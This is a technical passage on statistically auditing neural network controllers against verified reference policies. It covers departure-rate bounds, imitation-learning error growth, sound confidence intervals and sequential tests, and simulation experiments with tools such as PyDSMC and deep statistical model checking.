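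The probability of a departure is only an upper bound on the probability of failure. In the exact braking model, the two are equal because coasting below the line from a safe state always leads to a crash. With better brakes or a more cautious reference, most departures may be harmless, and the bound may be far above the true failure rate.

An auditor who simulates whole runs could also count collisions directly, which gives a bound at least as tight as counting departures does. Departures also show where the network goes wrong, including dangerous decisions in runs that ended well by luck, as when the parked car drove away.

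#### When stored runs of the reference are enough

With a single-action reference, the auditor can sample runs of either controller. If both controllers start in the same state and receive the same random disturbances, they pass through the same states until they choose different actions. Their first disagreement therefore happens at the same step in both runs, and if one run contains no disagreement, neither does the other. This is why both kinds of run give 89% in the table above.

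An auditor can therefore reuse one set of stored reference runs for many networks, without new simulation, by showing each network the stored states and checking whether it ever disagrees with the reference. The equality holds only for the probability of at least one disagreement. After the first disagreement, the network's run and the reference run diverge, so the number of later disagreements and the outcome can differ.

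The same reasoning covers a single-action reference that sometimes fails. If the reference fails with probability p, the network fails with probability at most p + P(at least one disagreement), because in a run without disagreements, the network fails only if the reference does too.

If the reference is permissive, a network can make no departures on the stored runs and still be unsafe, because it may take a different allowed action and reach states that those runs never visit. Suppose the stored runs come from a very cautious driver who starts at 100 m and 20 m/s, brakes at once and stops at 60 m, and that the reference would also have allowed coasting at every state along the way. A network that never brakes makes no departure in any of these states, but it crashes in every run when it drives by itself. With a permissive reference, the auditor therefore has to simulate the network's own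 runs.

### From a rate per decision to a rate per run

Auditors often measure the departure rate per decision, because single states are cheaper to check than whole runs. Converting it to a rate per run loses a great deal. If ε_t is the probability of a departure at decision t, and ε is the average over T decisions, then

P(at least one departure) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T = Tε.

A 20-second run in the braking example has 200 decisions. A departure rate of 0.0047 per decision guarantees only that the probability of a departure in the run is at most 200 × 0.0047 = 0.94. To show with this bound that at most one run in a thousand contains a departure, the auditor would need a rate of at most 0.001/200 = 0.000005, or one decision in 200,000.

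The probability that a run contains a departure depends on how the departures are spread over the runs. If no run contains more than one, it is 94%. If departures at different decisions are independent, it is about 61%. If all the departures are in a few runs that consist entirely of departures, it is 0.47%. The average rate of departures per decision is the same in all three cases, so an auditor who wants the probability per run should count the runs that contain a departure.

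The bound also requires the departure rate ε to be measured on states from the network's own runs or, for a single-action reference, from the reference's runs. The network that learned 0.09v departs in 0.1% of uniformly drawn states. Multiplying that rate by 70 decisions would suggest that at most 7% of runs contain a departure, but 89% do.

### Compounding error

Researchers in imitation learning, where a network learns by copying an expert, have studied the same problem by asking how much the network's errors worsen its performance. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound, with a regret bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

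Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the network disagrees with the expert at an average rate ε on the states that the expert visits. A first mistake at step t may leave the network lost for the remaining T − t + 1 steps, at a cost of up to 1 for each. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T ≤ T²ε.

With 200 decisions and ε = 0.0047, this bound is 188 out of a possible 200. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to problems in which the extra cost grows quadratically in T, so the bound cannot be improved in general. A safety audit avoids one factor of T because it counts a run only as failed or not, however many steps follow the mistake, so the bound on the failure probability is Tε, as before.

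Ross and colleagues also proved a bound of uTε on the extra cost when the rate ε is measured on the network's own states. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Braking for one step at 80 m adds only a short delay, whereas coasting at 41 m and 20 m/s leads to a collision even if the expert then takes over. If u stays small however long the task is, the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T.

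*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) later proved that better training cannot avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case. With N expert runs and |S| possible states, the loss can be of order |S|T²/N, even if the learner can query the expert at states of its choice.

Newer results are more favourable because they compare whole runs instead of single decisions. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the central theorem. For a deterministic expert, the loss is at most a constant times R·D, where R is the range of total reward in a run and D is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the probability distribution of the network's runs differs from that of the expert's runs.

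If the network is deterministic too, D is exactly the probability that a run contains a disagreement, which is the audit's rate per run. This is because a run without a disagreement is equally likely under both policies, and any other run is possible under only one of them. The length of the run has no further effect unless more reward can be lost in a longer run.

According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), this analysis gives a loss of order T·log|Π|/n for a network trained on n runs of a deterministic expert, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The 2020 worst case still holds, because if a policy can make a separate choice for every state and step, log|Π| also grows with T and the loss grows with T².

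These results depend on conditions that may not hold. Sriraman and colleagues considered an expert that sometimes acts at random. Once its error rate exceeds roughly 1/T, the number of runs needed to learn from the expert's runs alone grows exponentially with T. The number grows only polynomially if the learner can query the expert about states the learner itself reaches. This finding applies more to recorded human driving than to a deterministic verified controller.

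Continuous actions cause a more serious problem. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that learners cannot match the expert exactly in this setting, as the more favourable results assume they do. They construct systems in which disturbances die out quickly, both without control and under the expert, yet any smooth, deterministic network trained only on the expert's runs can make errors in use that are exponentially larger, in the length of the run, than its error on those runs. They use two possible systems that the training data do not distinguish, and a policy that imitates the expert well in both makes one of them unstable.

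The result depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. An auditor with a simulator does know this and can run the network to see whether small errors grow. So for a network with continuous outputs, a small average distance from the reference on stored runs is weak evidence, and simulating the network's own runs provides much stronger evidence.

### Regret and fidelity of a copied controller

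A network can be a good controller without agreeing with its reference. In *A Framework for the Competitive Analysis of Model Predictive Controllers*, Bellis, Denil and colleagues (2023) tried to prove a controller's quality directly. They define regret as the largest amount by which a controller's cost can exceed that of any alternative in a chosen class, so it measures the worst case rather than an average loss.

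Bellis and colleagues trained networks to copy two predictive controllers, one for a cart carrying a pendulum and one for a bicycle following a path. They then used Verisig, a program that computes which states a system with a neural controller can reach, to search for a run in which the network's regret exceeded a limit. If Verisig found such a run and it did not match the original controller's behaviour, they added the run's states to the training data, with the original controller's actions, and trained a new network.

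Neither example produced a network with a certified regret bound, and 20 rounds of retraining took more than 90 minutes. The networks may have been poor, but Verisig also overestimates the set of reachable states, so it may have rejected good ones. Bellis and colleagues proved that the general problem is undecidable. They also limited the alternative controllers to a finite set of control values, so a certificate would have covered only comparisons with controllers that use those values. The search did uncover a mistake in the cost function of the original pendulum controller.

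A successful certificate would apply only to the network. The network could then replace the predictive controller even where their actions differed, but the predictive controller might still have high regret. An audit by departures instead uses a proof about the predictive controller, but only as far as the network follows that controller.

Fidelity, the share of decisions on which a copy and its original agree, has a similarly loose connection to safety. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, worked in the opposite direction from most audits. They trained decision trees to copy neural networks that steer five drones on a grid, then checked the trees with a probabilistic model checker. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions.

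The checked model had a collision probability of 0.3%. Farooq and Iqbal derived the bound p + Tε to transfer this figure to the networks, but with p = 0.003, T = 200 and ε = 0.021 it comes to about 4.2, which is useless as a bound on a probability. They therefore simulated 10,000 runs of the networks and found collisions in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% for the checked model.

Other properties transferred less well. The model gave a 43.8% probability that the drones would capture all their targets in time, while drones controlled by the networks did so in 48.2% of runs. The results differ because the disagreements affected teamwork more than safety. About 68% occurred where a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% where another drone was close enough to risk a collision. The braking network that learned 0.09v, by contrast, disagrees with its reference in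 far fewer states, but in all of them one wrong decision causes a crash.

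## Estimating a departure rate from a finite number of samples

Farooq and Iqbal saw collisions in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated runs. Another 10,000 runs of the same drones would have given a slightly different percentage, because the runs are sampled at random. The true collision probability is the same for both samples, and neither determines it exactly. An audit likewise has one true departure rate p, and the samples only narrow down its value.

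Take a single region and a single yes-or-no question, such as "does the network depart from the reference in this state?" or "does this run contain a departure?". The auditor draws n states or runs independently and finds k departures. The probability of finding exactly k is

P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. This is the binomial distribution.

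### What a confidence level promises

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to compute the interval, a range of rates, from n and k. If many auditors each applied the method to fresh samples, at least 95% of their intervals would contain p. The share that does is the method's coverage. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound only if its coverage reaches the stated level for every possible p. Reaching that level on average over all p isn't enough, because an auditor is checking one network with one rate.

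After an audit, the interval either contains p or doesn't. The calculation alone doesn't show that p lies in this interval with probability 95%, because that would require an assumption about which rates were plausible before the audit.

The interval also gives no information about where in the region the departures lie or about errors in the simulator. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, more samples only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

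### Hoeffding's inequality and Clopper-Pearson intervals

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the observed share k/n is off by ε or more:

P(|k/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to the allowed error probability δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

To estimate the departure rate within an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445, samples are enough. An error of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many, about 1.84 million.

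Hoeffding's inequality is simple because it gives the same bound for every p, but that bound has to cover the worst case, so it requires more samples than necessary when p is small. Counts vary most when p is 0.5 and hardly at all when p is close to 0, which is where an auditor hopes to find the departure rate.

A Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself. At 95% confidence, its upper end is the largest p for which the probability of k or fewer departures is at least 2.5%, and its lower end is the smallest p for which the probability of k or more is at least 2.5%. Statistical software computes both ends as quantiles of a beta distribution. Budde and colleagues report that 9,701 samples are enough for an error of 0.01 even in the worst case, and they recommend this method over Hoeffding's for estimating probabilities.

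The difference is larger for small rates. If Farooq and Iqbal's 0.2% means 20 runs out of 10,000, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.12% to 0.31%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0 to 1.6%. The 0.3% they computed for their checked model lies just inside the narrower interval, so the simulation doesn't show that the networks are safer than the model.

### When no departures turn up

A good network may show no departures at all. If its true rate is p, then n samples are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the largest p for which this probability is still at least 0.05:

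p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If n independent samples contain no departures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the departure rate is close to 3/n for large n. To show a rate of at most 0.001 at this confidence level, the auditor needs 2,995 samples with no departures, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) = 2,994.2.

The braking network that learned 0.09v departs from the reference policy in exactly 0.1% of uniformly drawn states, so an auditor who draws 2,995 states has a 5% chance of seeing no departure. If that happens, the auditor's reported upper bound of 0.001 on the departure rate is correct, even though the network crashes in most runs that start near 100 m.

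A two-sided interval allots half of the 5% error probability to the lower end, so it needs 3,688 clean samples for the same claim. The auditor has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before sampling. Brorholt and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.00053 for their shielded ball after 10,000 safe runs, at 99% confidence. This matches the two-sided formula, whereas the one-sided formula gives 0.00046.

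The samples must be independent, and decisions within one run are not, so each run counts as one sample. Fifteen runs of 200 decisions with no departures therefore provide 15 samples rather than 3,000. They show, with 95% confidence, only that at most 18% of runs contain a departure.

If the audit allows no departures, a good network can easily fail. A network with a departure rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the permitted rate, has about a one in four chance of at least one departure in 2,995 samples. The auditor can reduce this risk by drawing more samples and allowing a few departures. In *Statistical Model Checking*, Legay and Delahaye (2010) use the term "single sampling plan" for a test with a fixed number of samples and a fixed limit on the number of departures. Each plan below supports the claim that the departure rate is at most 0.001, at 95% confidence.

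| Departures allowed | Samples | Chance that a network with rate 0.0001 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% |

An auditor who makes such a claim for each of several regions has to divide the 5% among them. Departures much rarer than these require special sampling methods.

### Unsound intervals in existing tools

The interval in most textbooks approximates the binomial distribution by a normal distribution:

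k/n ± 1.96 · √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n).

If no sample shows a departure, the normal-approximation (Wald) interval has zero width and contains only a rate of 0. Suppose the true rate is 0.001 and the auditor draws 1,000 samples. There is a 37% chance that none is a departure, in which case the interval misses the true rate. A nominal 95% interval therefore has a coverage of about 63%.

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of, mostly in versions from 2024 or earlier. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of eight tools used a sound method for probabilities, but three of them used the Hoeffding-type bound, which gives wider intervals than necessary. When the user fixes the interval width and the tool determines the number of runs, only two of ten used a sound method. UPPAAL SMC, the statistical tool in the family that produces many reference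 policies, used Clopper-Pearson intervals in both settings. They are unsound when the user fixes the width, because the tool recomputes the interval until it is narrow enough.

They also measured how much this matters in practice, for expected rewards rather than probabilities. On 44 benchmark problems at a stated confidence of 95%, the coverage of normal intervals from 1,000 runs was below 95% by a statistically significant amount in ten cases, though never below 91%. The common method of sampling until a normal interval is narrow enough fell short in 16 cases, with coverage as low as 72%. In a constructed example where a rare outcome carries a very high reward, normal intervals from 500 runs had only 39% coverage. Normal intervals are therefore often nearly right, but they are worst when the event of interest is rare, as it usually is in an audit. Their tool, MODES, now uses Clopper-Pearson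 intervals by default.

### Testing against a threshold

Sometimes the auditor needs a pass-or-fail decision rather than an estimate of the departure rate. With the sequential probability ratio test, described in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the auditor decides after each sample whether to pass the network, fail it or keep sampling. Younes and Simmons brought the test into statistical model checking, according to Zuliani's *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications* (2014).

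The auditor names an acceptable rate p₀ and an unacceptable rate p₁, say 0.0001 and 0.001. After n samples with k departures, the test compares how probable the data are under each:

L = [p₁^k (1 − p₁)^(n−k)] / [p₀^k (1 − p₀)^(n−k)].

Let α be the allowed probability of failing a network with rate p₀, and β the allowed probability of passing one with rate p₁. The network fails when L reaches (1 − β)/α and passes when L falls to β/(1 − α). If both error probabilities are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

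The arithmetic is easier with the logarithm of L, which starts at 0. Each departure adds ln(10), or 2.303, and each clean sample subtracts 0.0009. The network fails if the logarithm reaches +2.944 and passes if it reaches −2.944. A network with no departures passes after 3,270 samples, and one departure before then delays the pass by about 2,560 samples. If two departures occur within the first 1,846 samples, the network fails at the second.

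The rates between p₀ and p₁ form the indifference region, where the auditor accepts either verdict. A pass is therefore evidence that the rate is below 0.001, but not that it is as low as 0.0001. A fail is evidence only that the rate is above 0.0001, so a network with a rate of 0.0005 may fail.

Wald's limits are approximations. Legay and Delahaye explain that the two real error probabilities never add up to more than α + β, but one of them can exceed its target. In their example, with targets of 20% and 10%, simulation gave error rates of 17.5% and 8.2%. In the braking audit, each error probability can be at most 5.3%.

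The test can reach a decision with fewer samples than a fixed plan. For a network with a departure rate of 0.0001, it takes a little over 4,000 samples on average, while the fixed plan in the table that passes such a network at least 95% of the time takes 6,294. A narrow indifference region requires many samples, because the number grows with the inverse square of the region's width, as Zuliani notes.

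A sound confidence interval can also serve as a test. The auditor passes the network if the whole interval lies below the threshold, fails it if the whole interval lies above, and otherwise gives no verdict. This takes more samples than Wald's test, but the interval also shows how large the rate might be.

### Bayes factor tests and the prior

A Bayes factor test compares two ranges, such as p ≤ 0.001 and p > 0.001, and needs no gap between them. It requires a prior, a probability distribution that describes which rates the auditor considered plausible before sampling. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data averaged over the low range, divided by the probability of the data averaged over the high range, with both averages weighted by the prior. The test in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (Das and Prabhakar, 2022) accepts the low range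 when the factor reaches 1/β and rejects it when the factor falls to α.

Das and Prabhakar tested their method on robots moving around a grid. It needed fewer samples than Wald's test at the same stated error levels, and changing the prior affected the running time only slightly. When departures are rare, however, the prior can determine the result.

Suppose the auditor chooses a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and sets β to 0.05. The Bayes factor then reaches 20 after only 19 clean samples, and the test accepts p ≤ 0.001. A network with a rate of 0.01, ten times the limit, passes at least 82% of the time. This happens because the uniform prior puts most of its weight on rates far above 0.01. Nineteen clean samples are strong evidence against a rate of 0.5 but almost none against a rate of 0.01.

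This doesn't contradict Das and Prabhakar's theorem, which limits the probability of a wrong pass to β. Their proof treats the rate as a random draw from the prior, so the 5% is an average over all rates above 0.001. The theorem doesn't guarantee that limit for any particular rate, so the test is not sound in Budde and colleagues' sense.

The auditor could instead wait until the posterior probability that p ≤ 0.001 reaches 95%. With the uniform prior, this probability is only 2% after 19 clean samples and reaches 95% after 2,994, one fewer than the ordinary zero-departure bound requires. A more optimistic prior, the beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999, has a mean of 0.001 and reduces the number to 1,996, because using it is equivalent to adding 998 clean samples that were never drawn to the uniform prior.

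### Looking at the data more than once

An auditor who plans for 2,995 clean samples but finds one departure may be tempted to draw another 1,747, reaching the 4,742 that the table above gives for one departure, and pass the network if the new samples are all clean. If a second departure turns up, the auditor could extend the sample again, to 6,294.

Each plan in the table is valid by itself, but this combination isn't. A network with a true rate of exactly 0.001 passes at the first stage with probability 5.0%, at the second with a further 2.6% and at the third with a further 1.8%. This brings the chance of a wrong pass to 9.4%, and every extension would raise it further, because the auditor stops only after a favourable result.

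Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that, for some true rates, an auditor who recomputes the confidence interval after every sample is certain to exclude the true rate at some point. Their proof covers a class of intervals that includes Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson's. They also found that most earlier work on model checking decision processes with unknown probabilities made the mistake of recomputing intervals this way, which invalidates its correctness proofs.

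The simplest remedy is to calculate the number of samples in advance and check the result only once. Budde and colleagues also describe a two-step method, which uses part of the 5% for a rough estimate and then calculates from it how many more samples are needed. An auditor who wants to check several times can divide the 5% among the checks. With three checks at 1.67% each, passing at the first check takes 4,093 clean samples instead of 2,995.

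A confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, and with probability at least 95% all of these intervals contain p. The auditor can therefore check the results as often as they like, stop at any time for any reason, and report the latest interval.

One construction works like a bet against each possible rate q. The auditor chooses a distribution w over rates before sampling, and after n samples with k departures computes

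M(q) = ∫ u^k (1 − u)^(n−k) w(u) du / [q^k (1 − q)^(n−k)].

M(q) is the money a gambler would have after starting with 1 and betting that q is wrong, at odds that are fair if q is right. If q is the true rate, the probability that M(q) ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, by Ville's inequality. The auditor therefore rules out each q as soon as M(q) reaches 20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

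With a uniform w, the auditor needs 12,417 clean samples to rule out all rates of 0.001 and above, about four times as many as with a single look. With the optimistic beta distribution from the previous example, 4,742 clean samples are enough. If one departure occurs, the auditor continues sampling and needs about 7,200 samples in all. A poor choice of w increases the number of samples needed but never makes the interval unsound, whereas a poor prior in a Bayes factor test can lead the auditor to pass a bad network.

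Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on decision processes whose transition probabilities the program has to learn. They scored each method by the ratio of the samples it needed to those the best method needed on the same problem, averaged over all problems. Their best method, which bounds the value of a state directly instead of estimating each probability, scored 1.3. The betting method described here scored 1.5 with a uniform w, and Clopper-Pearson intervals with the error probability divided among widely spaced looks scored 1.6. A sound method from 2019 scored 50.

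An audit of a fixed network is simpler, with one stream of yes-or-no results, so an auditor shouldn't expect a fiftyfold saving. Part of that gain came from using the intervals to decide which actions to sample next. The small gap between 1.5 and 1.6 is more relevant, since it suggests that an auditor loses little by using familiar intervals and a few planned looks.

### PyDSMC

In 2025, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues introduced *PyDSMC*, a tool that applies these methods to neural controllers. It works with any simulator that follows Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for reinforcement learning, and needs no formal model. They argue that researchers too often judge a network by its score during training. When they ran separate evaluations throughout training, the training score mostly lay outside the evaluation's confidence interval, partly because the network keeps changing and exploring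 while it learns.

PyDSMC chooses a statistical method from the user's answers to four questions:

- Does the user fix the number of runs, or should the tool continue until the interval is narrow enough?
- Is the result of a run yes or no, a number between known limits, or a number without known limits?
- Is the allowed error absolute, such as 0.01, or relative, such as 5% of the estimate?
- Does the user want a sound method?

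For a yes-or-no property with a fixed number of runs, the tool uses a Clopper-Pearson interval if the user requests a sound method and a normal interval otherwise. For a specified absolute error, the sound method is also Clopper-Pearson, with the number of runs calculated in advance for the worst case. For a relative error, it is EBStop, which updates its estimate of the variance during sampling and tests after each run whether to stop. The default method is unsound, so an auditor has to select a sound one. No sound method exists for quantities without known bounds.

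Gros and colleagues evaluated networks on eight benchmarks at 95% confidence. They allowed an absolute error of 0.025 for the probability of reaching a goal, and a relative error of 2.5% for returns (total rewards) and run lengths. The run counts below are the number of runs after which the tool found the confidence interval narrow enough. It checked only after every thousand runs.

| Benchmark and property | Allowed error | Method | Runs | Estimate |
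|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, probability of reaching the goal | 0.025 absolute | normal, unsound | 2,000 | 0.49 |
| MountainCar, probability of reaching the goal | 0.025 absolute | normal, unsound | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Minigrid, discounted return | 2.5% relative | EBStop, sound | 249,000 | 0.14 |
| MountainCar, discounted return | 2.5% relative | EBStop, sound | 80,000 | 41.4 |
| Humanoid, undiscounted return | 2.5% relative | Student's t, unsound | 1,000 | 4,782 |
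| Humanoid, length of a run | 2.5% relative | EBStop, sound | 6,000 | 937 |

The large numbers for Minigrid and MountainCar can't be compared with the small ones above them, because both the property and the error criterion differ. The two Humanoid rows are a fairer comparison because their properties have the same error criterion and nearly the same spread, about 18% of the mean. The unsound method stopped at the first check, and by its own formula about 210 runs would have been enough. The sound method needed more than 20 times that many. The increase is much smaller for yes-or-no properties, where Gros and colleagues report that Clopper-Pearson intervals took about twice as many runs as normal intervals.

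An average score is also harder to estimate than a departure rate because a few runs can have extreme scores. In the video game Breakout, a run can score up to 864 points, but the network's average discounted score over 10,000 runs was 1.55. The sound interval went from 1.52 to 13.28 because the method had to allow for about 1.4% of runs reaching the maximum score. A departure check always returns 0 or 1, so no extreme value can distort the average.

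Two of the yes-or-no results show when unsound intervals matter. On Half Cheetah, a running robot, 0.9% of runs ended with a negative return, and the tool gave a normal-approximation interval of 0.49% to 1.31%. These figures are consistent with 18 runs out of 2,000, for which the Clopper-Pearson interval would be 0.53% to 1.42%, so the error is modest. On Minigrid, where the network has to avoid moving obstacles, the estimated collision probability was 0, and the estimate met the tool's precision requirement at the first check, after 1,000 runs. The evaluation continued for the other properties. An auditor who stopped after 1,000 runs without a collision could claim only that the collision probability is at most 0.3%.

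None of the benchmarks compares a network with a reference policy, but users can define their own properties as functions of the whole run, so it is easy to write one that checks whether a run contains a departure. An absolute error bound of 0.025 is useless for a departure rate near 0.001, and a relative error bound of 2.5% at that rate would take more than six million runs, even with the normal approximation. It is therefore better to fix the number of runs in advance, ask for a sound method and report the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval.

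## Experiments that run networks against a reference in simulation

PyDSMC works with any simulator, but a simulator alone doesn't show how well the best possible controller would have done. Deep statistical model checking, which Gros and colleagues introduced in 2020 and extended in 2023, runs the network inside a formal model. An exhaustive model checker can compute the optimal policy and its probability of success from the same model.

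### Deep statistical model checking

The model is a Markov decision process, and the trained network makes the choices that the process leaves open. A run goes as follows.

1. The tool sets the initial state.
2. It passes the state to the network, which returns an action.
3. The simulator draws the next state from the model's transition probabilities for that action.
4. The tool repeats steps 2 and 3 until the run reaches a final state or a step limit.
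5. It checks whether the finished run satisfies the property and records a yes or a no.

Suppose the braking vehicle is on a wet road, where a brake command takes effect with probability 0.9. At 43 m and 20 m/s the network coasts, so the next state is certain to be 41 m and 20 m/s. The network then brakes, and the simulator draws a random number to decide whether the command takes effect. After many such runs, the tool estimates the collision probability from the number that ended in a collision.

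A network can also choose an action that the model doesn't offer in the current state. Gros and colleagues send such a run to a "stalled" state, from which it never reaches the goal. Replacing the action with the network's next-best one would hide a fault.

They trained their networks with standard software, exported the weights and rebuilt each network inside the model checker. An auditor who does the same should check that the copy gives the same outputs as the original.

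None of these steps uses a reference policy. To count the network's departures from one, the auditor extends step 2 so that the tool also queries the reference on the same state and records whether the network's action is in the set the reference allows. The run then continues with the network's action.

### Racetrack

Gros and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game that researchers use as a benchmark for planning under uncertainty. A vehicle starts at rest on a grid and has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the controller changes the horizontal and vertical speeds by −1, 0 or +1 each, which gives nine possible actions. With 20% probability, the change fails and the vehicle keeps its old velocity, which simulates a slippery road.

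The experiments used three maps, called Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 to 50 for a crash. The statistical model checker was set to an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence and stopped each run after 10,000 steps.

The tool produced a heat map of each track by starting runs at rest in every cell and colouring the cell by the estimated probability of a crash. On Barto-small, most cells had a crash probability below 0.1, with higher values in the left turn before the goal. On Barto-big and Ring, the probability exceeded 0.5 over large parts of the track, even though these were the networks with the highest training scores.

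The 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately, so on a map with 500 open cells, about 25 estimates could be off by more than 0.01. This hardly matters for finding bad areas by eye, but it matters for a claim about the worst cell. The maps also cover only runs that start at rest, so they include fast states only where a run reaches them.

#### The gap to the optimal policy

A high crash probability may come from a poor network or be unavoidable on a slippery road. To tell which, Gros and colleagues raised the failure probability on Barto-big from 20% to 50% and used value iteration to compute the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from each cell. The network came close to this optimum near the goal line but fell well short elsewhere.

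This test was hard because the network had trained at 20%, while the optimal policy was computed for 50%. Part of the gap therefore comes from the change of road rather than poor learning. Even the optimal policy did not always reach the goal, so every possible network would have failed a requirement of 100%.

#### What the training scores hid

On Barto-big, the average training score rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 episodes (practice runs). The overall probability of reaching the goal also rose, but it fell below 0.25 in an area near the start. An engineer who looked only at the training score would have chosen the later network and missed this drop.

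On Ring, a network whose training runs always began on the starting line found a route along the bottom of the map and never learned to drive in the top part. Starting the runs at random points prevented this. In both cases, the heat map showed the engineers where more training was needed.

#### Cost

Gros and colleagues also divided each cell of Barto-big into smaller ones, which enlarged the model from millions of states to almost 150 million. The number of runs needed per starting cell hardly changed, but the computing time per cell grew in proportion to the length of the track because the runs took more steps.

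The quality of the network had a larger effect on the number of runs needed. Poor networks crash almost every time and good ones almost never, so both need only a few runs. Networks in between need the most because their results vary most. Sampling from every cell still took a lot of computing time, with the whole scaling study using 158,377 processing hours.

#### An early study without a reference

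In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) applied statistical model checking to neural controllers for a car that has to climb out of a valley, a two-legged walking robot and a magnet held in the air by a current. The walking robot's network had two layers of 400 neurons, too large for Verisig and similar exhaustive tools.

For each system, they asked whether a property held with a probability above a given threshold. The robot, for instance, had to walk a certain distance within five seconds without falling, tilting by more than 45 degrees or drifting too far sideways. Most questions needed between a few and a few hundred samples to answer, because the true probability was far from the threshold.

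The algorithm of Zarei and colleagues computes a Clopper-Pearson error bound after each batch of runs and stops as soon as the bound is small enough. They state a theorem that the probability of a wrong answer is at most the chosen level. However, checking the bound after every batch invalidates that limit, and the real probability of error can be much higher when the true probability is close to the threshold. Repeating each analysis 100 times revealed little of this excess error, since few of their thresholds were close to the true probability.

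### Paired runs

The simplest way to estimate how much worse the network is than the reference is to run each controller separately and subtract the results. In a paired design, both controllers start from the same state and receive the same random draws, so if the brakes fail in step 7 for one, they also fail in step 7 for the other.

Let X be 1 if the network's run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for the reference. The estimate from n pairs is the average of X − Y, and its variance is

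[Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)] / n.

The covariance is zero for separate runs, so pairing saves samples if the covariance is positive, meaning draws that make one controller crash tend to make the other crash too.

The coarse braking problem, with brakes that fail 10% of the time, shows how large the saving can be. The reference always brakes, and the network differs only in state (5, 2), five cells from the obstacle at two cells per step, where it coasts for one step before braking.

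| Starting states | Collisions, network | Collisions, reference | Variance per pair, separate runs | Variance per pair, paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always (5, 2) | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0.173 | 0.141 |
| (3, 2) in 95% of runs, (5, 2) in 5% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 0.302 | 0.0084 |

If every run starts in (5, 2), pairing reduces the number of samples needed by only about a fifth. With the mixed starts, it reduces the number by a factor of 36, so estimating the difference to within 0.002 at 95% confidence would take 8,100 pairs of runs instead of the roughly 290,000 needed if the two runs in each pair were separate.

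Both controllers behave identically in a run that starts in (3, 2), so X − Y is zero there. With a single-action reference, two paired runs can differ only after a disagreement, so the variance of X − Y is at most the probability that a run contains a disagreement. Pairing works best when disagreements are rare but both controllers often fail for the same reasons.

Pairing often doesn't help in a safety audit. A reference with a proof never collides in the model that the proof covers, so Y is always 0 and the covariance is zero. The auditor should then simulate only the network. Pairing still helps with quantities that vary under the reference, such as travel time, or when the simulator includes dangers that the proof leaves out, such as weak brakes.

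Pairing can even make the estimate worse. Suppose the reference passes an obstacle on the left and the network passes it on the right. A gust that pushes one vehicle towards the obstacle pushes the other away from it, so the covariance is negative and two separate sets of runs would give a smaller variance.

The simulator should draw a random number at every step to decide whether the brakes work, even if the controller doesn't brake, so that the draws stay matched. Otherwise, after the first disagreement, the two runs use different numbers for the same step. The estimate remains correct, but much of the saving may disappear.

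Pairing does not narrow a Hoeffding interval for the difference, because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance. The auditor can instead count the pairs in which only the network failed and those in which only the reference failed. A 97.5% Clopper-Pearson interval for each proportion then gives a sound 95% bound on the difference.

### A network with the reference as a fallback

In the comparisons described so far, the network controls the system unaided. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that checks each of the network's proposals during operation and keeps a safe plan in reserve. The reference is an ordinary predictive controller.

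#### How the fallback keeps the guarantee

The network proposes a plan for the next 10 or 20 steps. A filter uses the model to predict where the plan leads, and accepts it if it violates no constraint, ends in a region where a simple controller is known to be safe, and has an objective value at most slightly worse than that of the stored backup plan. Otherwise, the filter selects the backup. It carries out only the first step of whichever plan it selects.

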